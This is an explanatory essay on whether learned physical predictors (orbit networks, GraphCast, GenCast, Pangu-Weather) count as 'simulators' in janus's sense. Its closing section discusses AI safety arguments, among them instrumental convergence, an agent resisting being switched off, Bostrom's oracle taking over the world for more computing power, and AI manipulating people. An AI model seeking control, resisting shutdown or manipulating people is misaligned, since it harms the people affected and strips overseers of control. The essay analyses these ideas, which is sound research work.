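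A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so the force on it can't be calculated from its positions alone. This could have made the task unfair, but Vafa and colleagues allowed for it. In the solar system test, they scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the unknown mass. In the larger test, they gave the network two correct forces from every system they tested it on. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with masses drawn from the same range, where the motion of both bodies around their common centre reveals the ratio of their masses. That network's answers gave a force proportional to m₁e⁻ʳ, which is also wrong.

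A broader test used 100 small tasks whose answers were simple combinations of masses, positions and velocities, the quantities that determine everything else in Newton's mechanics. After further training on each task, the network often gave similar answers for very different physical situations and different answers for similar ones.

These tests measure what the network can reuse, which can differ from how it predicts orbits. The network might calculate something like a force in a form that brief further training can't use. Vafa and colleagues chose this method because people use such networks as a starting point for new tasks, and because a quantity may be readable from a network's internal values even if the network never uses it. At the least, a model can predict positions almost perfectly without acquiring a general understanding of gravity.

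### Ellipses and forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to the bins. When training begins, a network treats neighbouring bins as unrelated, so it has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues found that, in the network Vafa and colleagues had published, a linear formula applied to the internal description of each bin recovered only 86 per cent of the variation in the bin's true coordinate. A circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds of points. Any calculation of gravity needs the distance between two bodies, which a network can't work out reliably when it represents their coordinates this poorly.

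They then gave new networks the plain coordinates and trained them with squared error. Squared error doesn't blur these predictions as it does weather forecasts, because an orbit has only one possible next position. At first, small errors accumulated during rollouts until the simulated planet fell into its star or flew away. Adding random noise to the input positions during training taught the networks to handle imperfect inputs. The networks then predicted orbits more accurately than those trained on bins, regardless of the amount of training data.

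The number of past positions a network received had a large effect on what it learned. Liu and colleagues tested which quantities a linear formula could recover from the network's internal values. With 100 past positions, the formula accounted for 99.8 per cent of the variation in the dimensions and orientation of the orbit's ellipse, but only about 90 per cent of the variation in the force. With two past positions, it accounted for 99.9 per cent of the variation in the force and about 90 per cent for the ellipse. The network with the long context seems to have fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done, while the network with the short context seems to have worked from the force, like Newton.

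The network that fitted ellipses made better predictions, especially far into the future. A curve fitted to 100 positions is less affected by noise than a calculation from the last two.

For one planet and one star, the ellipse agrees exactly with Newton's law, and the two differ only in other situations. If a second heavy planet pulls the first one off its ellipse, someone needs the force law to add the second planet's pull and predict the new path. Liu and colleagues speculate that networks based on forces would handle unfamiliar situations better, but they did not test this.

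Their Newtonian network probably has the same weakness as the rule T² = a³. Every orbit in their data was around a star of the same mass. A planet's rough position and velocity can be estimated from two successive positions, but the strength of its star's pull can't, so the network must have stored that strength in its parameters. It would presumably predict the wrong orbit around a star of twice the mass, even though its internal values represent a force.

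The researchers' knowledge of physics also contributed. They tried a context of two positions because they knew Newton's equation needs only two, and they found the force inside the network because they knew to look for it. Someone studying data with an unknown law would have neither advantage.

### Inferring what the record leaves out

A list of positions doesn't include a planet's velocity or the mass of its star. A model that predicts the list well has to infer both, much as the best prediction for the two coins depended on which coin was probably in use. Any predictor can extract at most a probability for each possible hidden state, given everything recorded so far. Researchers call this set of probabilities a belief state.

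A small example shows how a belief state changes. An ant starts on one of three squares in a row, each equally likely. At each step it goes left, goes right or stays put, choosing at random among the moves that keep it on the row. The record lists these moves but not the ant's square.

Suppose the first move is to the right. The ant can't have started on the third square. The chance of moving right was 1/2 from the first square, where only two moves are possible, and 1/3 from the middle square. The chance that it started on the first square is therefore (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/3), or 0.6. It is now on the middle square with probability 0.6 and on the third with probability 0.4. It can go right again only from the middle, so the chance of that is 0.6 × 1/3, or 0.2. If it does, it is certainly on the third square, and the next move can't be to the right.

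The outputs of a perfect predictor therefore depend on the belief state, whether or not its network stores that state in a recognisable form.

Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network to predict the moves in a similar walk, which ran along two to five squares and always started from the first. With five squares, every network's top prediction was always a legal move. They then trained the networks further on small tasks whose answers depended only on the current square. A network that keeps track of the square should give the same answer after any two series of moves that end on the same square. The networks did this well with few squares and less well as the number grew, and the transformer did worst.

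The training task may explain this. On a row of five squares, the three inner squares allow the same moves with the same probabilities, so the next move doesn't depend on which of them the walker is on. The difference matters only later, when the walker may reach an end. A transformer can recompute the position from the full list of moves whenever it needs to, so the loss doesn't require it to keep a running record of the current square.

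Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing pieces. They trained networks on lists of moves from 20 million games, without showing them a board. They then trained a network further to output the whole board after a series of moves. Its boards often contained errors but still allowed exactly the same next moves as the true boards. In both the walk and the game, all the networks they tested tended to treat different states alike if the same moves were legal in each.

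Next-step prediction rewards a model for recovering as much of the hidden state as the next step requires. Two physical situations may produce the same next reading but differ in ways that matter to a physicist, such as how they would respond to a disturbance. A low loss doesn't guarantee that a model distinguishes them.

### Weather models without the butterfly effect

The full law of the atmosphere is too complicated to search for as a short formula, but meteorologists know how small errors should grow in it. In air that moves in eddies of many sizes, an error grows fastest in the smallest eddies and then spreads to larger ones. Making the initial error a thousand times smaller gains little forecasting time, because the smaller error grows faster. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense, and it limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather.

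Learned weather models lack the butterfly effect. Tobias Selz and George Craig found this in 2023 for Huawei's Pangu-Weather, and in 2026 for models of several other designs, including GenCast. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the result and looked for its cause. In the learned models, a small error grows at the same rate however small it is. The forecasts are still chaotic, since small differences do grow, but reducing the initial error keeps improving them past the point where it would stop helping in the real atmosphere.

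Neural networks can predict past weather from present weather, which should be practically impossible. Friction and mixing smooth out differences in the air. Running the equations backwards means undoing this smoothing, which magnifies every error. If a ripple in temperature fades to a tenth of its height every hour, an error of 0.01 °C grows to 10 °C after three hours of running backwards. Yet a network trained on ERA5 to run backwards remained useful for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for an identical network that ran forwards. ERA5 is not a pure test of the equations, because observations keep correcting it. But networks trained on the output of PlaSim, a simplified climate model that runs without such corrections, could also predict the past.

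Hassanzadeh and colleagues' proposed explanation is that the training data leave out small and fast motions. They tested it on the Lorenz 96 system, a set of equations that mathematicians use as a simplified model of the atmosphere. Their version has 8 slow variables for large weather patterns and 256 fast ones for small eddies. They trained 12 networks with the same design and the same squared-error loss. Some received only the slow variables and others received both slow and fast variables, at three different time intervals. Half of the networks ran backwards.

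Like the weather models, the networks with the least complete data forecast well, could also predict the past, and showed no butterfly effect. The networks with complete data behaved like the true equations, in that small errors grew rapidly and they failed when run backward. Their forecasts of the slow variables were also about seven times less accurate. All the networks used the same loss, so the tendency of squared error to produce averages can't be the main reason for the missing butterfly effect.

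Pangu-Weather showed a similar trade-off. It has four separately trained versions, with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. As the step got shorter, error growth looked more like the butterfly effect, and the useful length of the forecasts fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim that the one-hour version has the real butterfly effect. That version generates more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains, which is physically wrong. It also takes 24 times as many steps to forecast a day, so some of its inaccuracy may come from accumulated errors. The Lorenz system is cleaner evidence, although it is far simpler than the atmosphere.

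These results support the commenter who compared language models to GraphCast. The learned models predict large-scale weather using a rule that includes the average effect of small eddies but not the eddies themselves, so they don't step the real atmosphere forward. Physicists routinely use such rules. For example, the law relating a gas's pressure to its temperature is accurate and useful even though it doesn't describe individual molecules.

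Learned weather models retain part of the difference between past and future, though much less of it than the atmosphere has. Hassanzadeh and colleagues concluded that it goes too far to say these models have learned weather only as one might learn a film, which plays backwards as easily as forwards. Other tests have found that such models learn some real atmospheric dynamics, and in their own study the backward forecasts were consistently worse than the forward ones.

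### Storms outside the usual range

Storm forecasts show how far the learned rule extends. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared three learned probabilistic weather models, GenCast, FGN and Nvidia's FourCastNet 3, with ECMWF's ensemble of physics-based forecasts on 178 tropical cyclones. For about 90 per cent of the 41 storms tested from 2025, FGN gave the storm's actual positions a higher probability than the physics-based ensemble did.

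FGN and GenCast predicted the strength of storms less accurately, and both underestimated the strongest winds. Their winds resembled those in the ERA5 reanalysis, which also underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, even though the last stage of their training used ECMWF's operational data, where the winds are stronger. Chalumeau and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned weak storms from ERA5, but did not establish the cause.

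The models reproduced the relation between wind and pressure much better. In real cyclones, the strongest winds go with the lowest pressure. The rank correlation between the two was −0.88 in ECMWF's operational data, −0.84 in GenCast and −0.83 in FGN, where −1 would mean that one always falls as the other rises. FGN's training loss scores each variable separately, so it never directly rewards getting this relation right. A model can therefore learn a physical relationship that its loss doesn't directly measure, even if it gets wind speeds wrong and the loss does measure those.

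A better score also didn't always mean more realistic storms. GenCast scored better overall than FourCastNet 3 in the regions around cyclones, but it underestimated peak winds by more for the first six days or so.

Rare kinds of behaviour are harder to predict. According to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), Pangu-Weather predicted the tracks of cyclones between 2020 and 2024 better than conventional models overall, but did worse on the few that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. Its loss function, average absolute error, may be part of the reason, because it has much the same weakness as squared error when a storm could turn either way.

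The 178 cyclones all reached hurricane strength, but Chalumeau and colleagues didn't choose them for being stronger than the storms in the training data. In 2025, Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues studied the harder case of whether learned models can predict cyclones of a kind absent from their training data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues, who include Sun, list unprecedented extremes among the known failures of these models, but add that the models can apply what they learned from events in one region to similar events in another. A rule that carries over from one ocean to another is more general than a memory of local weather, but it may still fail on a storm stronger than any in the training data. Conventional models have an advantage on such storms because their equations don't depend on which storms have already happened. Chalumeau and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison in which conventional models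 forecast record-breaking weather better than learned models did.

### What a lower loss measures

janus's claim about loss is correct as a statement about the record, as the split of log loss into entropy and divergence showed. Whether a model's rule is also closer to the law of nature depends on how much of the law the record reveals, and on how often it includes the conditions where rival rules disagree.

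A model can have a lower loss than another but a worse law. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 planets, all at the Earth's distance from their stars. 999 of the stars have the mass of the Sun, and one has twice that mass. One model uses T² = a³, which gives the exact period for the first 999 planets but is wrong by 0.29 years for the last, so its average squared error is about 0.000086. Another model accounts for the star's mass correctly, but every period it predicts is wrong by 0.01 years, or about four days, so its average squared error is 0.0001. Training would favour the first model, although the second has the better law. If ten of the 1,000 stars were heavy, the first model's average squared error would be ten times larger, and training would favour the second.

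More varied data therefore help, but they don't guarantee success. The orbits that Vafa and colleagues simulated included stars of many masses, but their network still didn't learn a reusable force law. More complete data don't solve the problem either. In the Lorenz experiments, the networks with complete data came closest to the true equations but made the worst forecasts of the slow variables. A developer who chose among those networks by the accuracy of these forecasts would pick the ones that had learned least about the true equations.

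None of this counts against the weak claim, because the orbit and weather networks all generate sequences by a learned rule. The strong claim needs separate evidence, either from inside a network or from its behaviour under new conditions. The best evidence so far is the force that Liu and colleagues found in their two-position network. They obtained it by deliberately giving the network less information, which made it somewhat less accurate.

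## What is simulated when nobody wrote the data

A network can predict orbits or weather without learning the laws behind them, and it may still be a purer simulator than any language model. The argument is that a model trained on physical measurements has nothing to learn except the rule that leads from one reading to the next. The laws that govern air and planets are fixed, instruments take readings in the order of physical time, and no writer chooses the next reading.

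### The case for measurement predictors

A model trained on weather records learns the regularities of those records, which can change even though the laws of motion for air stay the same. If a city moves its thermometer from a park to an airport, the recorded temperatures follow a different pattern from then on. A weather record is still far more stable than written text, whose subjects and conventions can change within a few years. The order of the data matches physical time for weather, orbits and stellar brightness, but not for the patches of a galaxy image.

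A model has less to infer when nobody wrote the data. *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* (ryan_greenblatt, 2023) shows how much a text can leave open, using the opening of a news story in which the politician John McCain has been seen tending bar at a seedy nightclub. A model can't continue the story by simulating one particular author, because the opening doesn't reveal which author or newspaper it came from, so the model has to allow for all the possibilities.

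The author of *The algorithm isn’t doing X, it’s just doing Y*, a post on LessWrong, writes this idea as a formula. In slightly rearranged form, it is

P(next token | text) = Σ P(s | text) × Pₛ(next token | text),

where s runs over the possible simulacra. The weight P(s | text) is proportional to how common s is, multiplied by the probability that s would have produced the text so far. Suppose that 1 per cent of news stories are satire, and that a satirist would write the McCain opening once in 1,000 stories and a reporter once in a million. Satire then gets a weight of 91 per cent. From a few quick samples, Greenblatt estimated that an OpenAI model was about 90 per cent sure that the passage came from The Onion, a satirical newspaper.

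A commenter objected that a probability distribution can be split up like this whether or not the parts correspond to anything in the network or the world. With physical data, the parts can correspond to something definite. If s is the mass of a planet's star, astronomers can measure that mass by other means and check whether the model gives the right weight to each possible value, but nobody can check the weights a model gives to who might have written a sentence that the model made up.

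The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the model learns the rule, since the orbit networks predicted almost perfectly without learning a reusable law of gravity. Low loss doesn't guarantee good rollouts either. *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* shows this with an invented token, and the same example can be built with starlight. Suppose a model sorts brightness readings into bins, one of which is for a brightness no star ever has. At each step the model gives this bin a probability of 1 per cent, and after drawing it once, the model draws nothing else. This adds only 0.0145 bits to the loss per reading, but the impossible value will appear in 55 per cent of rollouts of 80 readings and nearly all rollouts of 1,000. Only a model with the lowest possible loss is sure to avoid such faults. Weather forecasters can catch some of them by comparing a ten-day rollout with the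 weather that followed.

### Storms as simulacra

The simulacra of a measurement predictor are the patterns that appear in its rollouts. An orbit network generates planets going round a star, and a model of stellar brightness could generate a flare, visible as a sudden rise in the readings followed by a slower fall. GraphCast generates storms, although it outputs only quantities such as pressure and wind at each grid point. A storm is similar to a glider in the Game of Life, where the rule is defined only in terms of cells and their neighbours.

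The resemblance is weaker inside the network. At each layer, GraphCast describes every point of its mesh with 512 numbers, most of which mean little on their own. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites these numbers as a combination of a few learned patterns called features. It had 4,096 features, and at most 32 could be active at any point.

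One feature in GraphCast was active mainly where there were tropical cyclones. It scored 0.48 on a scale where 1 means picking out every cyclone point and no others, while the best single number from the network scored 0.01. Strengthening the feature during a forecast produced stronger hurricanes, and weakening it produced weaker ones. The altered storms passed checks based on a conservation law and the balance of forces.

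Nobody could do this to a glider, because the Game of Life's rule contains nothing specific to gliders. GraphCast's rule does contain something about storms, much as a language model's parameters contain facts about the Eiffel Tower. GraphCast also has features that track the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is neither an input nor an output. MacMillan and Ouellette think that GraphCast infers the ice from its effects on the weather, but so far they have shown only a correlation.

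The network spreads its information about a storm across many features, however. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared GraphCast's features with 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019. They measured this spread for each property of a storm with a score that equals 4 when four features have equal shares. The score was about 18 for a storm's position, 60 for the shape of its pressure field and 703 for its intensity. The feature that best matched position was weak when Hurricane Dorian was forming in August 2019, matched the storm closely on 1 September, and faded before the storm did.

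In the early layers of GraphCast's 16, the best position feature matches where the cyclone is now. In the deeper layers, it more closely matches where the cyclone will be six hours later. When Liu and colleagues trained new autoencoders on the same layer, the individual features changed, but the information was again spread over several of them. The features are therefore partly a product of the method, and it would be wrong to treat any one of them as the model's representation of the storm.

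### Gliders seen through two sensors

GraphCast receives the whole atmosphere, so a storm is visible in its output at every step. Many records show far less. *Finding gliders in the game of life*, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, discusses such a case. Scientists who don't know the rules of the game have two sensors, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each reports whether its cell is live, which it is on 0.1 per cent of time steps. By chance, the second sensor should fire exactly 100 steps after the first on 0.0001 per cent of steps, but this happens a hundred times as often. The scientists suppose that some object, which they call a glider, travels between the sensors.

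They train a model to generate readings like the sensors', and it reproduces the surprising pattern. ARC supposes the model does this by filling a large grid with random cells and running the game for 1,000 steps. The model then contains real gliders, and an explanation of the pattern has to mention them. Five cells form a glider, nothing gets in its way, and it passes both sensors. ARC wants to use such explanations to decide individual cases. If one glider sets off the first sensor and a different one sets off the second, the usual explanation doesn't apply, so the pattern doesn't count as a glider. ARC isn't sure the method will work for large networks.

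A much simpler model could produce the same pattern just by remembering whether the first sensor fired 100 steps ago and, if it did, giving the second sensor a 10 per cent chance of firing. That model has no grid and doesn't represent anything moving between the sensors. Its rollouts would show the same traces of gliders as the other model's, so someone who has only the rollouts can't tell whether the model simulates gliders or just the intervals between readings.

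### People in front of a camera

ARC uses gliders as a stand-in for people. In a real case, it would like to tell whether the people on camera are safe or someone has tampered with the picture. Suppose a model learns to predict video from a street camera. No one wrote the video, but it shows people, and predicting the next few seconds well depends on what they are about to do.

For example, suppose a model is trained on video of pedestrians waiting at a red light, and 20 per cent of them cross anyway. A model that uses only this rate has an average log loss of 0.72 bits per pedestrian. Now suppose that a bus is about to leave from the other side in one case out of five, and that 60 per cent of people cross when it is there and 10 per cent when it isn't. A model that takes the bus into account has an average loss of 0.57 bits. Training therefore rewards a model for connecting people's movements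 with what they want, even though the video contains no statement of what anyone wants.

Records of movement have the same property. Someone's phone location data may show the same route to a station every morning until, one day, the phone turns back after two minutes and returns home. A model that has learned from many people's records how such mornings continue will predict a short stop at home and then a faster trip to the station, as if the person had forgotten something.

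Agents can therefore appear in the rollouts of a model that has never been trained on text, though it is unclear how much of an agent they are. The link between buses and crossing could be just a statistical rule, with nothing in the network that corresponds to a wish to catch the bus. A commenter on *The algorithm isn’t doing X, it’s just doing Y* recalls that people once expected chess to require general strategic thinking, until programmers solved it with methods that were useful for little else. Predicting pedestrians may also be possible with narrow methods that don't represent what pedestrians want.

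A simulated pedestrian also can't be given instructions the way a chatbot can, because the model takes in only images. But people in the street respond to signals, and the camera records their responses. If someone edits the last frame so that the light is green, the simulated pedestrian will probably cross. Adding a police officer with a raised hand will probably stop a simulated car. A "road closed" sign should turn traffic back if the training video included such signs and showed what drivers did next. A user can signal to the people in a rollout only in the ways that people were signaled to in the training video, and only if the camera captured the effect.

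### Setting a state and describing a character

A user of a language model can introduce a character with a few words, such as "a retired judge who distrusts doctors". The words name things the model has learned about, and the model fills in the rest. A weather model doesn't take words as input, so a user who wants to simulate a hurricane has to give it atmospheric conditions in which one will form.

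In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) started Pangu-Weather from average conditions, which produce no storms, and added one disturbance at a time. A region of low pressure in the subtropics grew into an Atlantic hurricane if it was initially more than about 5 hectopascals deep, or about half a per cent of normal air pressure. When they set the initial humidity to zero, no hurricane developed. A disturbance in the winter jet stream over the North Pacific produced the storms and fronts typical of middle latitudes. The results were physically realistic even though these starting points were unlike anything in the model's training data.

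Specifying a physical state takes more work than describing a character, but it is less ambiguous. The input to Pangu-Weather already specifies which low-pressure region the user means. If a prompt describes a character only as a judge, the language model has to fill in an age, a country and a way of speaking, and these may differ each time.

A weather model's input states can also be inconsistent with each other. GraphCast and GenCast each take two successive states of the atmosphere, and a user can put a typhoon near Japan in the first and near Mexico in the second. The analogy with physics fails here for the same reason it fails for a story in which a blue dress suddenly becomes red.

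Changing a feature inside GraphCast falls between describing a storm and setting its initial state. The user strengthens the "tropical cyclone" feature without working out the pressure and wind at every point, and the network supplies those details. This is closer to describing a storm, although the user writes no words.

### Whether the word adds anything

Engineers call a fast, learned replacement for a slow physical calculation a surrogate model, and GraphCast is one. If every model that predicts step by step is a simulator, calling GraphCast a simulator seems to add no information.

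In the comments on *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame*, Greenblatt made a related complaint about text. If the state of a simulation is the entire text so far, then any random process has a state and a rule, because its whole history counts as its state. A state is normally interesting because it makes the earlier history unnecessary. A commenter largely agreed and added that any interesting structure has to come from the data the model imitates.

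The word "state" is more informative for weather models than for language models. GenCast forecasts from two states of the atmosphere 12 hours apart, and the previous month's weather affects the forecast only through those two states. A language model may need the whole text, because a clue in the first chapter of a detective novel can determine the last chapter.

The distinction between simulator and simulacrum is less useful for models that predict physical measurements. With language models, it guards against the mistake in janus's parable of the student. Nobody attributes a typhoon's violence to GraphCast because it predicted the typhoon. As janus remarked of real physics, the difference between the laws and the things they govern is too obvious to need stating.

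The best reply to the charge that the word is empty is that it is useful where one rule can produce many things that behave differently, and the input selects among them. In a model of a single pump's vibrations at constant speed, the input has almost nothing to select, and "surrogate model" describes it completely. Pangu-Weather gives the input much more to select from. A tester who tried only lows 3 or 4 hectopascals deep could conclude that it was unable to form hurricanes, making the same mistake as someone who tests a language model with one prompt. Archetype AI's model is even more like a language model, because it was trained on several kinds of sensor together and has to infer from its input what kind of system it is predicting.

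This makes the word's usefulness a matter of degree, but it doesn't mean the word leads to new predictions. One of janus's defenders conceded that thinking about simulators is no more accurate than thinking about next-token prediction, but valued the idea because it shortens complicated thoughts.

### When a model simulates a process

The post *The algorithm isn't doing X, it's just doing Y* argues that if two tasks reduce to each other, it is meaningless to ask which of them a machine is "really" doing. Task A reduces to task B if any machine that does B can be used to do A with little extra time, energy or equipment.

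The test can be applied to weather models. One task is to give the right probabilities for the next state, and the other is to generate possible courses of the weather with the right frequencies. A model that gives the probabilities can generate weather through rollouts, by sampling one state after another. A model that generates weather can also be used to estimate probabilities, by running it many times and counting outcomes. A hundred runs are enough for a rough estimate of a common outcome, but a one-in-a-thousand outcome would take many thousands. Apart from such rare outcomes, predicting well in this sense is the same as simulating.

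The reduction fails for GraphCast because it outputs only the average next state, and no program can determine from an average whether a storm will turn or go straight. By this test, GenCast simulates possible weather, while GraphCast does so only over periods short enough for the outcome to be nearly certain.

A commenter on the post pointed out that exact reductions are rare, and that in disputed cases one task usually reduces to the other only in part. The commenter's example was Godot, a program for making video games, which produces convincing pictures of lit scenes using shortcuts that don't correspond to anything light really does. It would be a mistake to treat Godot as a simulator of light when predicting how a scene full of glass and mirrors will look. The post's author replied that all such statements assume normal conditions, just as saying that a desktop computer multiplies matrices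 assumes that it isn't inside the sun's corona.

This answer suggests that it is more accurate to say a model simulates a process only for certain quantities and under certain conditions. FGN, for example, simulates the tracks of tropical cyclones better than their strongest winds. No one is likely to find a definition of simulation that works for every purpose. The AI Alignment Forum post *When does one program simulate another?* collects arguments for showing that a given definition fails to do what its inventor wanted.

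The test also concerns only what a machine can be used for. Another commenter mentioned a program that prints a scream of pain when someone presses a button. A model that predicted pedestrians perfectly would pass the test for simulating their movements, but passing would not show whether anything in the model resembles their thoughts.

### Worlds whose rule is known

Models of invented worlds are arguably purer still. In the Game of Life, a cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its eight neighbours. Each of these nine cells is either live or dead, so there are 512 possible combinations. If a network learns to predict the next grid from the present one, researchers can test it on all 512 to find out whether it has learned the law exactly, which nobody can do for the atmosphere.

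Researchers who train a network on the Game of Life can also choose the training data. If a tenth of the cells are live at random, the chance that a given cell and its neighbours are all live is one in a billion, so the training data might rarely include that combination. The researchers can add examples by starting some games with more live cells, whereas meteorologists who want more examples of record-breaking typhoons have to wait for them to happen.

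The programmer who writes the rule of an invented world is a designer of the data rather than its author, like the meteorologists behind a reanalysis, but with complete control. A serious drawback is that we learn about networks from such a model, not about nature. The model also has little practical use, because the original program already gives the exact answer. And a network may not learn the world's law even when we know that law perfectly, since the orbit networks that failed to learn gravity were trained on simulated planets.

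On balance, the physics analogy fits models of measurements better than it fits language models, as long as the data follow physical time and training rewards correct probabilities. GenCast is the clearest working example. Its states are physical, it predicts the next state from the previous two instead of the whole past, and researchers can check its rollouts against what the atmosphere did. Models of invented worlds match the analogy even more exactly, so they, if any, are the purest case. Separating simulator from simulacra still matters most for language models, because a few words can replace one character with another who has opposite goals, and because people readily mistake the character for the model.

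## Which safety claims need human authors

Distinguishing the simulator from its characters also separates two reasons for thinking that a language model might be safe. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Language models are not inherently safe* described the hope that the model isn't an agent and that the character it generates imitates a human. If both are true, the character is an agent that is "aligned-by-default", meaning that it has acceptable goals without anyone having worked out how to instil them. It would run on a model with no goals of its own, much as people run on physics.

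The claim about the model rests on the training method, while the claim about the character depends on what people wrote.

*Simulators vs Agents* (WillPetillo, 2025) presents simulator theory as a third view of AI. Many people in the technology industry see AI as a tool that is dangerous only when someone misuses it, while in many safety arguments it is an agent with its own goals.

### What follows from training by prediction

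Prediction training compares a model's output with something already on record. Suppose a weather model is training on data from a September day in 2005. It gives probabilities for the air pressure over one town, and the training program calculates the loss by comparing them with the recorded pressure. No output can change that pressure. If someone had published the forecast at the time, ships might have stayed in port or people along the coast might have panicked, but the loss would be the same.

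In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a reward that depends on what happens next. AlphaZero learned chess this way, by playing games and strengthening the choices that led to wins. Rewards for results can favour gaining resources or control, because these help with almost any goal. Safety researchers call this instrumental convergence and expect it in capable agents with very different goals. janus argued that prediction training gives GPT no direct incentive to gain resources or control. Training never samples the model's output, so the output never becomes an action whose consequences could lower the loss.

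This claim requires only that the data exist before training begins, so it holds for both novels and measurements of starlight. The training procedure matters more, and in this respect some weather models are slightly worse than base language models. For example, GraphCast's multi-step training could favour forecasts that were easier for the model to use as inputs for the next step. But it couldn't reward making the weather itself more predictable, because the recorded weather was fixed.

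*Language models are not inherently safe* contains the objection that prediction and reinforcement learning differ less than they seem to. One could train a text predictor by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each correct guess of the next token. This isn't quite equivalent to training with log loss. If a phrase continues with one word 70 per cent of the time, the best strategy is to guess that word every time, so the predictor isn't rewarded for learning the probabilities. But each guess affects only its own reward, as in ordinary prediction training. The incentive to influence events depends on whether training scores consequences, which the name of the method indicates only roughly.

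The post concludes that the danger comes from the computation a trained network performs, and that the training method matters only because it makes some computations more likely. janus's claim about incentives is compatible with this. That claim doesn't guarantee that a network has no goals, since training might produce goals that it never rewarded.

The argument that a base model isn't an agent is separate from the comparison with physics. In it, janus reasoned that an agent that valued accurate prediction would try to make text easier to predict, try to improve its own abilities, and resist being switched off. Alexander, in *Janus Simulators*, recalls similar worries from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that an oracle might take over the world to get more computing power for its answers, or even reduce the universe to a uniform goo so that "a uniform goo" would be the right answer to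 every question. Alexander points out that GPT doesn't even behave like a human predictor, who might phone a librarian to find out how a text continues.

The corresponding behaviour for a weather model would be to seek out places with steady weather, but GraphCast cannot choose which place to forecast. Like the claim about incentives, this argument does not depend on human authors, though there is less to explain when nobody would mistake the model for an agent.

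### Predicting agents with any goals

A predictor without goals can still predict agents that have them. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom janus quotes, compared GPT-3 to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents. janus turned this into the prediction orthogonality thesis, that a predictive model can simulate agents with any goals and any level of skill up to the limit of the model's power. The thesis follows if intelligence can go with any goal, which is the older orthogonality thesis, and if agents are predictable in principle.

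The thesis implies that lowering a model's loss doesn't push it towards generating agents that pursue their goals more effectively, or towards any particular goal. For example, if a record shows a beginner playing chess, the best prediction includes the beginner's blunders. Developers can also train a model to reproduce behaviour that is hard to describe as a goal, such as indecision or willingness to accept correction, by supplying examples of it. However, the thesis also allows a model to simulate malicious characters as readily as good ones.

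The thesis depends on data that shows how agents behave, which can be street video as well as writing. It is only trivially true of a model of starlight, because there are no agents for it to apply to. Even in text, many predictions don't concern an agent. janus gives the example of the year in a timestamp, which a model predicts from its knowledge of the world.

The record may not even need to show anyone pursuing a goal. janus cites the Decision Transformer, a sequence model that learned from random behaviour and still behaved very effectively. For example, walkers might start on square 0 and take three steps, each left or right with equal chance. Each record begins with the number of the square where the walk ended. One walk in eight goes right three times and ends on square 3. A model trained on many such records and given "3" as its opening will continue with right, right, right. The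 result looks like the route of someone determined to reach square 3, but no walker in the data had a destination, and the purpose came from the user who specified the outcome.

### When a prediction is also an action

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, expects future AI to be ruthless by default, but he doesn't think the language models of the time were scheming. His explanation depends on an unusual feature of training models to predict text, which is that it turns observations into behaviour. When the next letter in a document is "a", training makes the model more likely to output "a" in the same context. Byrnes calls this a "magical transmutation" to emphasise how strange it is.

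Human learning has no such shortcut. When people listen to someone, their brains predict sounds, but to speak, their brains have to send commands to their mouths, and there is no simple way to translate the sounds into those commands. People imitate only if something makes them want to. In Byrnes's example, people are more likely to take up skateboarding when someone they admire does it, and less likely when someone they despise does.

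Predicting text and writing text both produce words. Suppose a user describes a chest pain, and the model predicts that a considerate adviser would write "see a doctor today". When a program sends those words to the user, the prediction becomes advice. The consideration people showed in their writing can reappear in the system's behaviour without anyone defining or rewarding it. Byrnes thinks human-like desires, habits and beliefs come with the behaviour because they underlie it.

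A predicted temperature isn't an action in this sense. Suppose a model trained on a building's sensor data predicts 17 °C this evening with the heating off and 21 °C with it on. Displaying these predictions doesn't change the heating. To control it, an engineer has to add a program that compares the predictions and switches the heating on or off, and someone has to set the program's goal, such as comfort, a low bill or the preservation of old paintings. The temperature record is equally consistent with all three goals, so the goal can't be learned from it.

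Byrnes makes the same point with a waterfall. Watching water run off a cliff teaches him what water does but doesn't make him want to jump. He extends the point to people. Someone who watches a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream learns that queueing leads to ice cream and that nobody minds, but has no reason to join the queue unless they already want ice cream. An agent without social motives could learn a great deal about human feelings and use it only to manipulate people. By the same reasoning, knowing how pedestrians behave doesn't make a system care about them.

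Some measurements also record human actions. If the building's sensors recorded the position of a heating dial that the residents turned, a model could predict the next position and a motor could set the dial to it. The system would copy the residents' preferences about warmth, even though nobody had written them down. The residents turned the dial to get warm, not to express anything, so this isn't authored data. Byrnes's argument therefore requires a record of human actions in a form that the system can repeat. Text is a very large record of this kind and covers medical advice, apologies, arguments and promises, while the dial's positions cover only warmth.

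### The persona selection model

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues applies simulator theory to AI assistants. Prediction training teaches a language model about a wide range of personas, including real people, fictional characters and earlier AI systems. These provide many possible versions of the Assistant, the character whose replies a chatbot gives. Post-training then works as evidence about which version is correct. If developers train the model to give a particular reply to a message, versions of the Assistant that would have given that reply become more probable. Marks and colleagues recommend predicting what the finished product will do by asking what the Assistant would do.

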